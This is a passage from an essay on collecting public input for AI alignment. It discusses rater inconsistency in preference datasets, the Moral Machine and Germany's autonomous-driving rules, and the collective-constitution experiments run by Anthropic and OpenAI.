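Of the 44 cases, 25 were classified as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can look either balanced or evasive.

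These proportions describe only ratings already known to conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters gave conflicting scores to 20% of all the pairs of similar prompts examined in PRISM, but that the typical rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of her own pairs. Both figures can be correct only if raters with many pairs were much more consistent than raters with few, or if the second figure leaves out some consistent raters. Because PRISM's participants scored several models' replies together, the same greeting might also have received a high score beside a poor reply and a low score beside a better one.

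The PluriHarms results are less alarming. When two prompts meant the same thing, a rater's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so carelessness may explain some of the inconsistency but probably not all of it. They also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of it, so weighting a panel by demographics would not remove it.

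Even stable preferences may be the wrong thing to pool. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a record of choices leaves out. Two raters may choose the same reply about care homes, one because it respects the father's wishes and the other because it is shorter, but their preference data will be the same.

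They also object that developers confuse judgments about a particular norm, such as whether a reply is rude, with preferences about which reply is better overall. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than pooled preferences. A court interpreter, for example, should translate an insult faithfully even if everyone in the courtroom would prefer a milder version.

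Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate these standards. Someone would still have to decide whom to include, and people who fail to agree may still have to vote. But the proposal suggests a better use for a panel, which is to ask its members what rules they could accept and why.

### Should a car spare the young?

Public answers about self-driving cars seem to conflict with an official rule. In the Moral Machine experiment, a young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. Awad and colleagues took the 492,921 participants who had completed a questionnaire and divided them by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Every subgroup favored sparing the young, so reweighting these participants by any one of those characteristics would not have reversed the result.

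Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had already reached a different conclusion. The transport minister had appointed its 14 members, who included professors of law and philosophy, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation. All but one were men. They held five full meetings, consulted outside experts and rode in experimental cars.

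The commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The commission was closer to public opinion when it put human life above animals and property, and when it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

In an interview with the trade publication Just Auto, Christoph Lütge, one of the members, explained the rule on age by saying that human dignity is inviolable. If that is the reason, the rule doesn't depend on how many people favour sparing children. Awad and colleagues agree that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

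In 2021 Germany passed a law that prohibits self-driving systems from considering personal characteristics when they cannot avoid endangering someone's life. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) points out that the law does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may favour a pedestrian who is crossing legally over one who is not.

It is also unclear whether the public really disagrees with the commission. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine was bad at detecting a preference for equality because it forced participants to choose whom to kill. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain what rules the cars should follow. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When others could also choose to treat both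 equally, 97.9% did. With that option, about 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally, as the German rule requires.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues object that the wording favoured equality, because only the other two options mentioned killing. In a second study, Bigman and Gray used an equality option that also mentioned killing, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Using a different sample may have caused some of the fall. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender. Opinion was closely divided on pedestrians who break the law, an issue on which the German law is unclear, and 53.1% preferred to spare pedestrians who obey the law.

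Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had adjusted sliders to show how much each characteristic should matter. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common choice was the middle of the slider, which meant equal treatment, but on age most people still favoured the young. However, users had just made 13 decisions about whom to kill, and each slider started at a position estimated from their earlier choices, which may have influenced where they left it.

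The public therefore probably agrees with the commission about gender, fitness and status, while the evidence on age conflicts. Both results on age could be accurate, because someone can think cars should ignore age and still save the child when forced to choose. Preference data also come from forced choices, so a rater who compares two replies that each take a side on abortion can't record that she would rather the chatbot took no side.

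People may also answer differently as customers and as citizens. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier studies that surveyed nearly 2,000 people about self-driving cars. Respondents thought a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but would prefer to buy one that put the occupants first. A panel could therefore support different rules depending on which question the developer asked.

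According to *How does the method change what we measure?*, one sensible use of such surveys is to find where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes proposals to combine ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgment. Neither approach treats the majority's answer as final.

### Asking the public for principles

A developer can also ask people for written principles instead of choices between replies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than crowdworkers' choices. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested this approach in the experiment that Huang and colleagues describe.

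The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and ideas that this kind of training could not implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275.

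Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cutoff was a score of about 0.723.

The process required more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls it a kind of majority rule. The published group sizes are 708 and 386, which oddly add up to more than the 1,002 participants. If everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about 89% of participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.7, too low for inclusion.

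The scoring protects the smaller opinion group but not a minority within either group. If 5% of the larger group rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.95 and pass easily, even if it concerned only that 5%.

Participants mostly agreed with one another. On a typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points. But agreeing that "AI should be respectful" is easier than deciding what to do when principles conflict. One of the resulting principles favours the "most friendly" response, and another favours the one that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". If a user asks whether she was wrong to stop speaking to her brother, the friendliest response may not be the most objective. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

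About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version emphasized impartiality and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

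The public's model was also less representative of Americans' political opinions, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, participants across the political spectrum seem to have wanted a chatbot that stays out of political arguments. Pooling their political opinions would not have revealed this preference.

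Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely the model followed its constitution, so this is uncertain. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow each principle.

OpenAI has also sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025 it reported that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed responses to prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

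Participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reviewing the Model Spec. An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. But this model had already learned from human preferences during training, as OpenAI acknowledges, so its rankings might have matched the participants' regardless of what the Model Spec contained. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the responses again without the Model Spec.

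The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed changes, then adopted some, deferred some, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers considered risks that participants had little reason to think about when ranking individual responses, such as large-scale political persuasion with AI.

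This can be a good reason to overrule a panel, but it means the participants only advised OpenAI. OpenAI did not ask them whether they endorsed the final proposals, and it says public input is less likely to change its highest-level rules.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment and similar ways of gathering public feedback. It has also suggested that future work could define several sets of default behaviour for people with different values.
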